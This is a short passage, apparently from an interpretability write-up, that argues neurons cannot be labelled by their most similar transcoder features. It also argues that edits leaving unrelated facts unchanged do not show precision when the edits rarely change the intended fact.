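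We also can't give a neuron the label of its most similar transcoder feature. Ye and colleagues matched each neuron's output vector with the most similar feature, and only 5.7% of neurons had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while 41% had none above 0.3. We can't tell from this experiment whether the transcoder split the neurons' concepts into simpler ones or found directions that the original layer doesn't use.

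An ablation or edit that leaves other behaviour unchanged supports a neuron's label only if it also changes the behaviour that the label predicts. The edits left other facts, such as Japan's continent, unchanged 94% to 99% of the time, but they changed the intended fact only about 1% of the time or less. An edit that does almost nothing will leave other facts unchanged, so the high scores are not evidence that the edits were precise.
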